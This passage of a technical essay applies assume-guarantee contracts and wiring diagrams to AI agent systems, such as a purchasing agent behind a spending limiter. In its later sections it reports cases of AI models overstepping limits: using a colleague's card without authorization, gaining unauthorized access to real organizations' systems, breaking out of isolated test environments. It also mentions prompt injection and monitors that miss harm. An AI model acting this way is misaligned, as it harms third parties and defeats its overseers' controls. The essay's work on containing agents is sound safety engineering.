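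*Contract-Based Hierarchical Modeling and Traceability of Heterogeneous Requirements* (Naik, Pinto and Nuzzo, 2024) defines one contract as refining another if it has a weaker assumption and a stronger guarantee. Suppose a system uses a temperature sensor that is accurate to within 0.5 degrees, provided the air is between 0 and 40°C. A new sensor that is accurate to within 0.2 degrees between −20 and 60°C has a contract that refines the old one. The engineer can install it without redoing any proofs, because its contract implies the old one. A sensor that is accurate to within 0.2 degrees only between 10 and 30°C has a contract that does not refine the old one, because the system may need a reading at 5°C.

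### Two servers that both send too much

Suppose two servers exchange requests, and each promises to send at most 100 per second if the other does. These promises don't ensure that either server stays within the limit. If both send 200, each server's assumption is false, so both promises are kept. From "P implies Q" and "Q implies P" we can infer only that both servers stay within the limit or neither does. The standard way of composing assume-guarantee contracts doesn't help, because the composite guarantee is just that both implications hold.

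*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) studies when this kind of circular reasoning is valid. In one of its examples, a system promises never to send a 1 if it never receives a 2, and another promises never to send a 2 if it never receives a 1. Here the two promises do guarantee that neither system sends its forbidden message. Only one system can act at a time in the paper's model, so one would have to send its message before receiving the other's, which would break its promise. This argument doesn't apply to the two servers, because they exceed the limit at the same moment.

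### Complying for another half second

To repair the argument, we make each promise reach ahead. Let C₁(t) mean that server 1 has sent at most 100 requests per second from time 0 to time t, and define C₂(t) the same way for server 2. The new contracts say that for every t ≥ 0,

C₂(t) ⇒ C₁(t + 0.5) and C₁(t) ⇒ C₂(t + 0.5).

We also require both servers to comply at time 0. We get C₁(0.5) and C₂(0.5) from C₁(0) and C₂(0), then C₁(1) and C₂(1), and so on. After 20 steps, this shows that both servers comply for 10 seconds. The argument uses only the ordinary composition rule, since the two contracts and the starting condition together imply the joint guarantee.

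The table compares the half-second promise with two ways of reading the original one, "if the other server complies, so do I". One reading applies the promise to a whole ten-second recording, so a server has to comply only if the other complies for all ten seconds. The reading in temporal type theory is stricter, because "A implies G" holds on a window only if G holds on every smaller window where A holds.

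| What the servers do | Original promise, judged on the whole recording | Original promise in temporal type theory | Half-second promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 jumps from 80 to 200 at second 3, server 2 at second 4 | Both keep it | Server 1 breaks it | Server 1 breaks it |
| Server 1 jumps at second 3, server 2 at second 3.2 | Both keep it | Server 1 breaks it | Both break it |
| Both jump at second 3 | Both keep it | Both keep it | Both break it |
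| Both send 200 from the start | Both keep it | Both keep it | Both keep it |

Temporal type theory therefore detects a server that exceeds the limit first, but not two servers that exceed it at the same time. The last row shows why we need the starting condition.

The half second could be much shorter, as long as it doesn't keep shrinking from step to step. Also, only one server's guarantee needs to extend ahead in time. If server 2 promises only that C₁(t) ⇒ C₂(t), then C₂(0) gives C₁(0.5), which gives C₂(0.5), which gives C₁(1).

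### One step longer

Abadi and Lamport use a similar repair in *Conjoining Specifications* (1995). Their earlier paper wrote a specification as E ⇒ M, where E is the assumption about the environment and M is the guarantee, and judged it on the whole behavior. A system could then violate M first, as long as its environment violated E later. The newer paper requires M to hold at least one step longer than E. For every n, if E holds for the first n states, M must hold for the first n + 1. The case n = 0 requires the system to start correctly, so they don't need a separate starting condition.

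Their Composition Theorem also covers assumptions about the world outside the system. Roughly, we have to show that the outside assumption and the components' guarantees together imply each component's assumption and the guarantee for the whole system. The system then keeps its guarantee at least one step longer than the outside assumption holds. For example, if the servers also rely on their clients to send few requests, the servers stay within the limit at least one step longer than the clients do.

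Abadi and Lamport argue that the stronger form requires nothing extra from a component's builder. A component could take advantage of the weaker form only by violating M in response to a violation of E that hasn't happened yet, which is impossible. They expected the theorem to be useful mainly for reusable components, whose builders don't know which systems will use them. At the time, they had applied it only to toy examples.

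A similar argument applies to an inertial machine, whose present state fixes its output for a short time ahead. Suppose server 1 is a total machine that fixes its output half a second ahead, and that it satisfies C₂(t) ⇒ C₁(t) for every t and every possible input. If server 2 has complied up to time t, it might comply for another half second, and then server 1 would have to comply for that half second too. But server 1's output for that time is already fixed, so it will comply whatever server 2 does next, and therefore keeps the half-second promise.

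A server that instantly copies the other's rate is not inertial. It satisfies the original guarantee but not the half-second one, because when the other server jumps to 200, the copying server jumps at the same moment. If we connect two such servers to each other, we get the identity machine's loop again, and their shared rate can vary in any way. A server that copies with a half-second delay satisfies both guarantees, provided its initially stored rates are within the limit.

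The two arguments are similar, but neither result follows from the other. Schultz and colleagues prove that a loop has at least one future, or that it has at most one, while Abadi and Lamport, working in discrete time, prove that every future complies. A server can also keep the half-second promise without being inertial, for example by responding instantly to every request but never sending more than 100 per second.

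### "Never" and "eventually"

The induction fails if we replace "never" with "eventually". In Abadi and Lamport's modified example, each system guarantees that it will eventually send its message if the other eventually does. If each waits for the other to go first, neither sends anything, and both guarantees still hold. Looking ahead doesn't help, because there is no first moment at which either system fails.

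The induction works for safety properties, whose violations show up within some finite time. Abadi and Lamport's theorem requires the assumptions to be safety properties, but the guarantees may also say that something eventually happens. Every property in temporal type theory is a safety property, so every assumption meets this requirement.

Adding a deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property, but it can change which system has to act. Suppose each system promises to send its message by second 10 if the other does. Neither can have missed the deadline before second 10, so the half-second version requires each to send its message by then even if it has received nothing. Two systems that wait for each other now violate their contracts. If only one of them makes the half-second promise, it has to send first, and the other can still wait.

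The induction works even if the property doesn't glue. Suppose the limit is 6,000 requests in any minute. A server that sends 150 per second complies over every half second but breaks the limit after 40 seconds. C₁(t) covers everything since time 0, so each step of the induction extends one compliant recording and never has to join short ones.

### Contracts that follow the wiring

Bakirtzis and colleagues adapt the contracts that Schultz and colleagues attached to machines. The adapted contracts combine along a wiring diagram in the same way, but they consist of allowed pairs of input and output values at a single instant rather than allowed signals over time.

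For the two servers, this gives a composite contract that allows the rates to be both at most 100 or both above 100. If we instead read each contract as "A and G", the composite allows only rates that are both at most 100. But this assumes what we wanted to prove, because server 1's contract then also limits server 2.

Bakirtzis and colleagues' main example, a drone with a sensor, a controller and flight dynamics, has the same difficulty. The pitch angle, which travels along a wire from the dynamics to the sensor, must stay between −35 and 35 degrees. The composite contract is the same whether this limit is in the contract for the dynamics or the one for the sensor. But if only the sensor's contract has the limit, the dynamics could produce a pitch of 40 degrees, which the sensor's contract forbids. They therefore put the limit on the dynamics, and add that the designer has to make sure separately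 that the system runs.

These contracts are easy to calculate with. If each wire has its own range of allowed values, combining contracts mostly means finding where two ranges overlap. As of 2020, no software implemented the method, though Bakirtzis and colleagues thought existing software for wiring diagrams could support it. The contracts are too simple to describe delays or history, so they can't express the half-second promise or a pilot's reaction time, both of which temporal type theory can express.

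Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, include time by considering one step of a Moore machine at a time. The engineer chooses a set of safe states and checks two conditions:

- In a safe state, the machine's output meets the guarantee.
- If the machine is in a safe state and its input meets the assumption, its next state is also safe.

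Suppose each server copies the other's rate at every tick, and a state is safe if the rate is at most 100. A safe server sends at most 100 now, whatever it receives. If it also receives at most 100, it will be safe at the next tick. The wiring must also ensure that the servers' guarantees imply their assumptions, which it does because each server guarantees exactly what the other assumes. So if both servers start in safe states, they stay safe forever. The circular dependence causes no problem here because each output depends only on the present state.

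This approach replaces an induction over the whole system with a check of each machine and a check of the wiring. It also covers machines that move to their next state at random, which temporal type theory doesn't. However, its contracts describe only single states, so a rule about the past minute would require a machine that records that minute in its state. Capucci and Myers plan to extend the method to properties of whole histories and leave practical software to future work.

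### Contracts that software can combine

In temporal type theory, a person usually has to find the proof. Other researchers restrict the language of contracts so that software can do more of the reasoning. *Pacti* (2023) presents a tool for computing the composite of several contracts whose assumptions may mention only a component's inputs. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) automates the same operations for GR(1), a limited form of temporal logic. The main task in both is to eliminate the variables on the inner wires, which corresponds to "there exist hidden signals" in the strongest outer contract. GR(1) can require an event to recur forever, which no contract judged on finite recordings can do. But it describes time in discrete steps, so an airplane's continuous climb would need an approximation.

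A single restricted language may not suit every part of a robot. In *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (2024), the top layer of a control system divides a map into cells and works only with the order in which the robot visits them. The layer below plans trajectories through continuous space. To show that the trajectories carry out the top layer's plan, an engineer has to compare contracts in two different languages.

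Naik and colleagues translate between such languages with contract embeddings, which they explain using rounding. If we round 2.8 and 2.5 up to whole numbers, both become 3, so comparing the rounded numbers wrongly gives 2.8 ≤ 2.5. If we instead round the first number up and the second down, any ≤ comparison that holds after rounding also holds for the original numbers. This method misses some true comparisons, such as 2.3 ≤ 2.6, because the rounded numbers are 3 and 2. An embedding applies a similar pair of approximations to a contract's assumptions and guarantees, so that refinements proved in one language hold in the other.

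*Contract Embeddings for Layered Control Architectures* (2025), by the same researchers, uses embeddings to design a robot's control layers so that they meet both the overall plan and local safety requirements. Each layer can keep its own specialized methods. Temporal type theory needs no rounding, because a single proof can refer to both the map and the trajectory. But someone has to translate each layer into behavior types and find that proof.

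## Can a system containing an AI agent be specified in this way?

An AI agent is harder to describe than a pilot or a furnace, because no one can write down in advance how it will respond to every message. But it still exchanges signals with its surroundings over time, which is all it needs to do to count as a machine in this framework. We can prove a limit on what the whole system does without assuming anything about the agent's behavior, as long as the wiring diagram includes every connection the agent has.

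### A language model with ports

Most AI agents consist of a language model and a program that runs it in a loop. The model reads a text, called its context, and writes a continuation. If the continuation contains a tool call, such as a request to search the web or send an email, the program carries it out and adds the result to the context. The model then continues the updated context.

We treat the agent as a machine that receives user messages and tool results on its input ports and sends replies and tool calls on its output ports. Each port carries an event stream, in which every event is a piece of text with a time. The machine's state includes the context, any memory that the program keeps elsewhere, and whatever the model has written so far of its next reply. Schultz and colleagues developed the definition of a machine for systems such as electric circuits and robots. Its application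 to a language-model agent is new, as are the purchasing example below and its proof.

*Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) lists two ways in which LLM-based agents differ from classical automata. A language model has no closed list of possible actions, and at each step it acts on its whole context rather than on one symbol at a time. We can still define the machine, because the set of possible events can be infinite, and so contain every text, and the state can contain the whole context. But the machine has far too many states to examine one by one. A model that chooses from 100,000 word pieces can write 10⁵⁰ different texts that are ten pieces long.

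Other papers describe agents with related mathematics. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes an agent by its interface instead of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and connects agents with wiring diagrams. *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (Wang, 2026) uses partially ordered multisets, which record which events come before others. Sheaves on intervals also record how much time passes between events, which we need for a rule such as "at most $1,000 in any 60 minutes".

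### Sampling, crashes and response time

A machine's input map is deterministic if a state and an input allow at most one continuation. Language models usually fail this condition. They calculate a probability for each possible next word piece and pick one at random, so an agent given the same context can make a purchase in one run and ask a question in another. We could treat the random numbers and the computer's timing as further inputs, which would leave only one continuation but would only move the uncertainty outside the machine. A machine with many possible continuations can still satisfy a contract, as long as all of them satisfy it.

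The input map is total if every combination of state and input allows at least one continuation. It is not total if our model of the agent ends when the program crashes, so we add a "crashed" state in which the agent sends nothing. The map is still total if the agent refuses to answer, because a written refusal is an output and silence is an event stream with no events. We also have to decide what happens when the context is full, or when messages arrive faster than the agent can read them.

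We therefore learn little about whether an agent is useful from knowing that it is total, since an agent that crashes immediately and stays silent forever can be total. If we want an answer, we need a contract that requires one by a deadline.

Inertia, the third condition, requires the present state to fix the output for a short time ahead. An agent's response time may not be enough to guarantee this. If the agent takes at least two seconds to respond to a message, nothing that arrives now can affect its output during the next two seconds, but any random choices the model makes in that time still can.

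We can rely only on the delay after the last random choice. Suppose the program takes a tenth of a second to send a finished message or tool call. If the state includes everything being sent, it determines the output for the next tenth of a second. This amounts to putting a delay box after the agent.

The agent then counts as a total machine, and any wiring of total machines is total. So any number of such agents can exchange messages in any arrangement, and the model of the whole system will always have at least one possible future, and usually many.

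### A spending limit

Suppose a company lets an agent buy office supplies. The agent sends purchase requests to a limiter, a small program that approves or rejects each one. A payment service executes each approved purchase in 0 to 5 minutes. The company requires that payments total at most $1,000 in any 60 minutes.

This requirement doesn't glue. If the service pays $600 at minute 10 and another $600 at minute 50, the window (0, 40) contains only the first payment and (20, 60) only the second, so both comply. But (0, 60) contains both, a total of $1,200, so it doesn't comply. An auditor who checked the two 40-minute logs separately would find nothing wrong, even though the logs overlap by 20 minutes.

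The rule counts payments and ignores refunds. If refunds could cancel payments, a clip that showed a large payment but not its refund might break the rule even though the full recording did not. In temporal type theory, a contract that holds for a recording must also hold for every clip of it, so a contract couldn't express that version of the rule.

To keep payments to at most $1,000 in any 60 minutes, a limiter has to enforce that limit on approvals over 65 minutes, because payments 60 minutes apart can come from approvals 65 minutes apart. If it used a 60-minute window, it could approve $600 at minute 0 and another $600 at minute 62. If the first payment took 5 minutes and the second went through immediately, the payments would occur at minutes 5 and 62, only 57 minutes apart.

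The company switches the system on at time 0, and the contracts apply from then on:

| Component | Contract |
|---|---|
| Agent | None |
| Limiter | Approvals in any 65 minutes total at most $1,000. |
| Payment service | Every payment carries the number and the amount of an approval given since time 0 and at most 5 minutes earlier. No two payments carry the same number. |
| Whole system | Payments in any 60 minutes total at most $1,000. |

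The payments are exposed, and the requests and approvals are hidden. By the composition rule, we have to show that the component contracts imply the last line for all possible requests and approvals:

1. Take any 60-minute period, from t to t + 60, and consider the payments in it.
2. Each of these payments has its own approval for the same amount, because no two payments carry the same number.
3. A payment at time p has an approval between p − 5 and p. Since p lies between t and t + 60, all these approvals lie between t − 5 and t + 60.
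4. That period lasts 65 minutes, so by the limiter's contract the approvals total at most $1,000. The payments have the same total.

Like the airplane's guarantee, this one holds only on windows that contain time 0. A recording that starts later can show a payment without its approval. Suppose one starts at minute 100 and contains a $5,000 payment at minute 102. The approval could have come at minute 98, so the recording is consistent with the payment service's contract. The limiter's contract holds too, because the recording contains no approvals. But the payment exceeds the limit.

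### The limiter at work

The limiter can keep its contract whatever the agent requests. It stores each approval for 65 minutes, and it approves a new request only if the total, including that request, is at most $1,000. For example:

| Minute | Request | Approved in the previous 65 minutes | Decision | Time of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $600 | $0 | Approve | Minute 10 |
| 48 | $600 | $600 | Reject | |
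| 50 | $400 | $600 | Approve | Minute 55 |
| 69 | $300 | $1,000 | Reject | |
| 74 | $500 | $400 | Approve | Minute 74 |

At minute 69, a limiter that looked back only 60 minutes would no longer count the first approval, so it would approve the $300. If the service then paid immediately, the payments from minute 10 to minute 69 would total $1,300.

The extra 5 minutes come from the variation in the payment delay, not from its length. If every payment took exactly 5 minutes, payments would be as far apart as their approvals, and looking back 60 minutes would be enough. If payments took between 2 and 5 minutes, the limiter would have to look back 63 minutes.

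The limiter also has to allow for error in its own clock. If the clock gains one second every minute, 65 minutes on the clock last only about 64 real minutes, so the limiter has to look back slightly more than 66 minutes by its own clock to cover 65 real minutes.

The limiter's contract and the payment service's contract don't contradict each other, because a system in which the agent never requests anything satisfies both for any length of time. They also don't require the system to buy anything. A limiter that rejected every request would satisfy its contract, so a company that wants its supplies needs another contract, such as one that sets a deadline for approving requests that fit within the limit.

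### No other way to pay

The proof doesn't depend on what the agent requests. The agent could request a million dollars every second, or follow instructions that a dishonest seller has hidden on a web page, and the limit would still hold. The company could replace the language model with a newer one without redoing the proof. Only the limiter and the payment service need contracts, and both are ordinary programs that engineers know how to check.

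But the guarantee is useful only if the agent has no other way to pay. The requirement concerns the payment service's output port, not all the money that leaves the company. If the agent finds a manager's credit card number in an old email, it can buy directly from a seller's website. The proof would still be correct, because those purchases don't appear on the port, but the company could spend far more than $1,000. A seller could also keep the card details from an approved purchase and use them to charge for a subscription.

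To make this assumption explicit, let P be the payments made by the payment service and Q all the payments from the company's accounts. The company needs Q = P. The company's bank and card issuer, rather than the agent, should guarantee this by refusing every payment that doesn't come from the service.

An agent may well use a payment card that no one meant it to use. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a simulated task from the training of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to buy a ticket and had no card of its own, but it could access a colleague's. It noted that using someone else's card without clear authorization might be financial misuse, but used it anyway because the environment was only a sandbox.

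### Connections that nobody drew

Anthropic's assessment mainly covers four incidents in which a real connection was missing from the plan. An outside company had built cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models were supposed to attack a fictional target. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they did. In all four, models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In one, the model also tried to find money for a phone number it needed.

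A wiring diagram of the planned exercise would have had no port to the internet. A guarantee proved from this diagram might not have held for the system that actually ran. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. It also faults the models for tending to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the written records of what the models did, and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which had happened in January 2026, and found it only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

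Checking the network connection is easier than reading transcripts. An engineer can add the network boundary to the diagram as a port, with the contract that nothing leaves through it. Testers can try to reach an outside address before each run, and a firewall can block all traffic during the run.

A diagram that is correct at the start may not stay correct. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In that case, the components themselves made a connection that a diagram of the isolated environment would not have shown. The firewall therefore needs its own contract, which must hold for every input, including any that an agent designs to get past the firewall.

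Drawing a connection in the diagram doesn't make it safe, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. A diagram of this test would have included the internet port. The engineer also has to limit what such a port may carry, for example with a list of permitted addresses.

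### Error rates

Even if the diagram is complete, a contract can't express some requirements. Suppose the company wants fewer than one in a thousand of the agent's purchases to be the wrong item. As with the pilots' compliance rate, no contract can express this, because a recording with one wrong order is possible whether the error rate is high or low. Schultz and colleagues planned to study internal valuations, a way of assigning probabilities inside a topos, to add probabilities to machines.

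One reply is to replace the rate with a count. "At most three orders from new suppliers in any 24 hours" has the same form as the spending limit, and a limiter can enforce it the same way.

Alternatively, we can keep the proof unchanged and assign probabilities to the contracts separately. Suppose the limiter has at most a 1% chance of breaking its contract during the year, and the payment service has at most a 2% chance. Then the chance that at least one of them breaks its contract is at most 3%, even if the two failures tend to happen together. If neither does, the proof applies, so the chance that the system exceeds the spending limit is also at most 3%. The agent adds nothing to this figure. The 1% and 2% have to come from statistical evidence about the components.

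### Keeping a secret

Suppose the agent also negotiates prices, and must not reveal to a seller the highest price that the company would pay. The company sends this maximum to the agent through an input port. The table shows the opening offers of three possible agents:

| Agent | Offer if the maximum is $800 | Offer if the maximum is $900 | Reveals the maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $700 | $700 | No |
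| B | $790 | $790 | No |
| C | $700 | $790 | Yes |

No contract can permit A and B but rule out C. A contract that A and B satisfy has to allow all four of their recordings. C has only two recordings, one shared with A and the other with B, so it satisfies the contract too. We have to compare C's two runs to tell that it reveals the maximum. Computer scientists call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. The argument applies to any machine, with or without an AI. It follows from the definition of a contract, although Schultz and colleagues don't make it.

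We can compare runs within the theory by placing two copies of the agent side by side and treating them as one machine. Both copies receive the same messages from the seller but different maximums, and the contract requires them to make the same offers. This is an ordinary contract on the pair, and C violates it.

With a language model, the two copies also have to use the same random numbers, since otherwise their offers could differ by chance. Even then, the contract rules out some agents that keep the secret. Suppose an agent flips a coin to choose between offering $700 and $790, and heads means $700 if its maximum is $800 but $790 if its maximum is $900. The seller learns nothing about the maximum, because both offers are equally likely either way, but two copies with different maximums and the same coin flip would make different offers. Proving that a real agent satisfies the contract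 for all messages would also require analyzing the language model itself.

It is often easier to change the wiring, as in the purchasing example. If the secret is a password, a separate program can store it and enter it when the agent needs to log in. If nothing the agent receives depends on the password, the agent can't reveal it. This doesn't work for the maximum price, because the agent needs to know it to negotiate. A filter that blocks every message containing the secret doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the agent could write the price in words or the password backwards.

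### Harm that no port measures

"Do no harm" can't be stated as a proposition about the signals on an agent's ports, because harm can depend on facts those signals don't carry. Suppose the agent orders the same peanut cookies for two offices, and someone in one of them has a severe allergy that isn't on record. The requests, approvals and payments are the same for both orders, so any contract on these ports must allow both or forbid both. This limit also follows from the definition of a contract.

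A more serious example is one of Anthropic's incidents, in which the model attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. The same actions would have been acceptable against the intended target.

Such harm can be hard to detect even afterwards. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses a language model to look for dangerous behavior, would have caught the incidents. In one case it would have, but probably only because the model being monitored noticed the harm and wrote about it. Anthropic suggests it may be hard to tell from that transcript alone that any harm occurred.

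The usual reply is to make part of the harm visible. If the company keeps a list of allergies and connects it to the limiter, "no order contains a listed allergen" can be stated as a contract. The company could also require a person to approve every order, but a port can only show that someone clicked "approve", not that they read the order.

The airplane example also uses a substitute for what we care about, since its contract concerns altitude rather than collisions. The substitute works because an airplane that is higher than every obstacle can't hit one. For most kinds of harm, we have no simple physical fact like this to connect the harm to something we can measure.

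### Agents that start other agents

Schultz and Spivak define a system as a fixed, finite number of components, with connections that the engineer specifies in advance. Many AI agents can start helper agents while they work. If the purchasing agent starts three helpers, each with its own limiter, the four can together spend $4,000 in an hour even though every limiter keeps its contract.

But if all the requests go through the original limiter, the number of agents doesn't matter. We can draw a single box around all of them and treat it as the agent, with a state that includes how many there are. The proof still applies because it requires no contract for this box.

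When the helpers need separate limits, the engineer can draw a fixed number of places in advance, say ten, and make each place's connections apply only while a helper occupies it. Spivak's contracts for airplanes that move in and out of contact use the same kind of condition. If each of the ten places has its own $100 limiter, the total is again at most $1,000.

Banu's software also lets agents load new tools while running, but it checks capabilities first so that the agents can't gain extra privileges this way. According to Banu, the rules for connecting components guarantee that their interfaces are compatible, but only experiments can establish how well the components perform together.

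All these replies assume that the agent can start helpers and load tools only through channels the engineer controls. If it can rent a server and start a helper there, that helper is outside the box, and its purchases don't have to go through the limiter.

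## What would show that an AI agent keeps its contract?

A composition proof takes the components' contracts as premises, so its conclusion is only as reliable as they are. The purchasing agent needed no contract, but many agents do. Suppose a shop's support agent answers customers and pays refunds, and the shop relies on three contracts:

- The agent pays a refund over $100 only after a manager has approved it.
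- Every customer message gets a reply within 60 seconds.
- No reply misstates the refund policy.

Engineers can enforce the first two from outside by controlling what leaves the agent. The third depends on what the text means, so they have to prove that the language model satisfies it or test how often the model fails to.

### Blocking an action before it happens

A small program between the agent and the payment system can hold every refund over $100 until a manager approves it. We then prove that this program enforces the contract for every possible agent. For the second contract, a timer can send "We'll get back to you soon" after 55 seconds of silence. This satisfies the contract as written, though the shop probably wanted more than an automatic message.

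*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends this idea to formal contracts in general. To use a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the contract allows the call. A checker called the Airlock verifies the proof and only then executes the call. The paper proves that the contract's constraints hold throughout execution for every agent, including a malicious one, so nobody has to analyze the agent's reasoning. The mechanism can also protect the agent. For example, the Airlock can hold a payment until the agent proves that the work is complete, then release it without asking the client again. So far the construction covers one agent under one contract.

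The check has to come before the action. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj point out in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) that some agent frameworks let a checker see a tool's result but not stop the call. Such a checker could hide the receipt for a $500 refund from the agent, but it couldn't stop the refund. Engineers also have to decide what happens if the checker crashes. If a crash lets every action through, we can use the contract as a premise only if we also know that the checker doesn't crash.

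A physical system may have to act well before a violation to prevent it. A car that travels at 30 meters per second and brakes at 7.5 meters per second squared needs 60 meters to stop, so a program that keeps it from hitting a wall must start braking at least 60 meters away. If rain halves the braking force, the car needs 120 meters. The guarantee therefore depends on a model of the car and the road, as well as on the program.

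Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can be enough, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms and bring water if needed. Before the robot senses anything, a check of its plan can rule out visits during rest periods. Only current sensor data can reveal that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and only a check during movement can keep the robot's motion safe. Their position paper sketches an architecture in which each layer's guarantee holds with some probability.

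### Watching without blocking

Other systems monitor contracts without necessarily preventing violations. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) expresses an assumption and a guarantee as temporal logic formulas about the agent's sequence of tool calls. For example, if a policy service provides valid authorization data, the agent must keep refunds within the authorized limit. During a run, the software sets the contract's value to "idle", "active" or "fail". Two values would not be enough because a contract with a deadline can be unsettled before the deadline.

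In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) adds soft rules, which an agent may break if it recovers within k steps. Hard rules must always hold. A contract consists of preconditions, invariants, limits on the agent's authority, and recovery actions, and the whole contract only has to hold with probability p. Bhardwaj proves that contracts compose along a chain of agents under four conditions, including that the first agent's guarantee implies the second's precondition.

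In the main experiment, seven language models acted as financial advisers in 420 sessions. On average, they satisfied 97.3% of the hard rules with a contract in place and 96.1% without one. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the seven models. A program that blocked every hard violation would have scored 100%, so the experiment mostly measured monitoring and correction.

The paper's main result is that the software detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with contracts and almost none without. In the sequel, Bhardwaj and colleagues concede that an agent without the monitoring software has no way to report a soft violation, so the comparison shows only the value of having the software and is not evidence that contracts improve behavior. The first paper withheld some formulas because of a pending patent, but the sequel prints them and reports that the patent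 claim has been withdrawn.

None of these monitoring systems is built on sheaves or temporal type theory. They treat a run as a sequence of steps, which makes the order of events easy to express but not the time between them. *Sheaf-Theoretic Planning* (2026) uses sheaves on closed time intervals to plan for several agents. It covers an interval with subintervals that together make up the whole, and the histories on the subintervals determine the history on the whole interval. This works for histories, but a rule such as "at most $1,000 in any 60 minutes" doesn't glue under such a covering, because a history can satisfy the rule on every subinterval and still break it on the whole interval.

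An engineer can also use model checking to analyze the ordinary program that runs the language model. Model-checking software explores every state the program can reach, assuming that the language model could choose any option at every step. If some path leads to a large refund without an approval, the software outputs that path. For instance, a retry after a lost connection might skip the approval step. If the software examines only logs of past runs, its result covers only those runs.

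### Proving something about the network

A filter can't reliably block replies that misstate the refund policy, because recognizing them is about as hard as writing correct ones. We could instead try to prove that the language model itself keeps the contract. After training, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so in principle we can prove that its output stays within some limit for every input in a given range.

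Suppose a two-neuron network receives a number x between 0 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, 1 − x), and the output is their sum. The output is always 1, but we only want to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's value can be anything from 0 to 1, so looking at them separately only proves that the sum is at most 2. If we split the range of x at 0.5, then on each half one neuron is at most 0.5 and the other is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1.5. To prove a limit of 1.1 this way, we need ten pieces.

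Splitting each of five inputs into ten pieces would give 100,000 combinations, and with a thousand inputs the method is unworkable. Better tools split on whether each neuron is active, but 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns, so the tools have to rule out most patterns without checking each one.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues managed this for ACAS Xu, an experimental collision avoidance system for drones that is related to TCAS. It used 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. By 2022, the annual competition for verification tools included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the tools only had to prove that the classifier keeps its label when one given picture changes slightly.

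Apart from the problem of size, a contract about refund policy is harder to verify because someone would have to define mathematically which texts misstate the policy, and the proof would have to cover every message a customer could write. Verifying a property for one message and its near variants would not help much.

For networks that control physical systems, researchers can look for a certificate, a function whose existence implies the property they want. If a function V is nonnegative in every state, is at least 1 in every failure state, and never rises on average from one step to the next, then the chance of ever failing is at most the starting value of V. Suppose a robot crashes if it gets 100 centimeters from the middle of its lane. Each second, its distance from the middle grows or shrinks by 1 centimeter with equal probability, and once it reaches the middle it stays there. Let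 V be the distance divided by 100. If the robot starts 2 centimeters from the middle, the chance it ever crashes is at most 2%.

To check V, we only have to examine single steps, but the conclusion covers runs of any length. In the May 2026 research plan *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann acknowledges that finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be feasible. The plan is for AI to do the hard search for certificates and for a small trusted program to check them.

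Capucci and Myers offer another way to reduce the work. We can prove a contract for a simple machine and transfer it to a complicated one, provided we have a map from the complicated machine's states to the simple one's that agrees with every step. For the refund program, the simple machine could keep only the amount and whether a manager has approved it, if nothing else affects how the program handles refunds. Such a map is much harder to find for a language model, whose next word can depend on its whole context.

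### Counting failures

The shop therefore has to rely on tests for the refund policy. Suppose 300 test conversations contain no misstatement. If the agent misstated the policy in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million conversations without a misstatement.

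This calculation assumes that the shop chose the number of conversations in advance. If its staff stop when the results look good, they will certify a bad agent more than 5% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this with a betting game. To show that the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time, we start with $1, multiply our money by 1.125 after each success, and halve it after each failure. If the success rate is 80%, we break even on average, since 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.

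The argument for the robot's certificate now applies to the money. If the agent never has more than an 80% chance of success, whatever happened before, the chance that we ever reach $20 is at most 5%. So we can stop and certify the agent as soon as we reach $20, which takes 26 successes if there are no failures. In simulations of 8,000 agents with a success rate of exactly 80%, we wrongly certified 4.7% of them with the worst of six betting strategies.

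### How failure rates combine

We can add the limits on failure rates, as we did for the limiter and the payment service. If the support agent's three contracts fail in at most 1%, 2% and 3% of runs, the total is 6%, so all three hold with probability at least 94%. If the rates are exactly 1%, 2% and 3%, the possible range is narrow:

| How the failures are related | Probability that all three contracts hold |
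|---|---|
| No two occur in the same run | 94% |
| Independent | 94.1% |
| They overlap as much as possible | 97% |

If the 1%, 2% and 3% limits each come from a test with 95% confidence, we can be only 85% confident that all three hold.

The sum is less useful for unreliable components. In Bhardwaj's example, five agents in a chain each keep their contract with probability 95%, and each of the four handoffs between them succeeds with probability 98%. If we assume independence and multiply, the whole chain works with probability 71.4%. Without that assumption, we can guarantee only 67%. For four components that each work 75% of the time, we can't guarantee anything, because their failure rates add up to 100%.

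Bensalem and colleagues use the chain rule of probability to calculate the exact probability that all the contracts hold, without assuming that they hold independently. They multiply the probability that the first contract holds by the probability that the second holds when the first does, and so on. To estimate the second probability, engineers have to test the second component on runs in which the first kept its contract.

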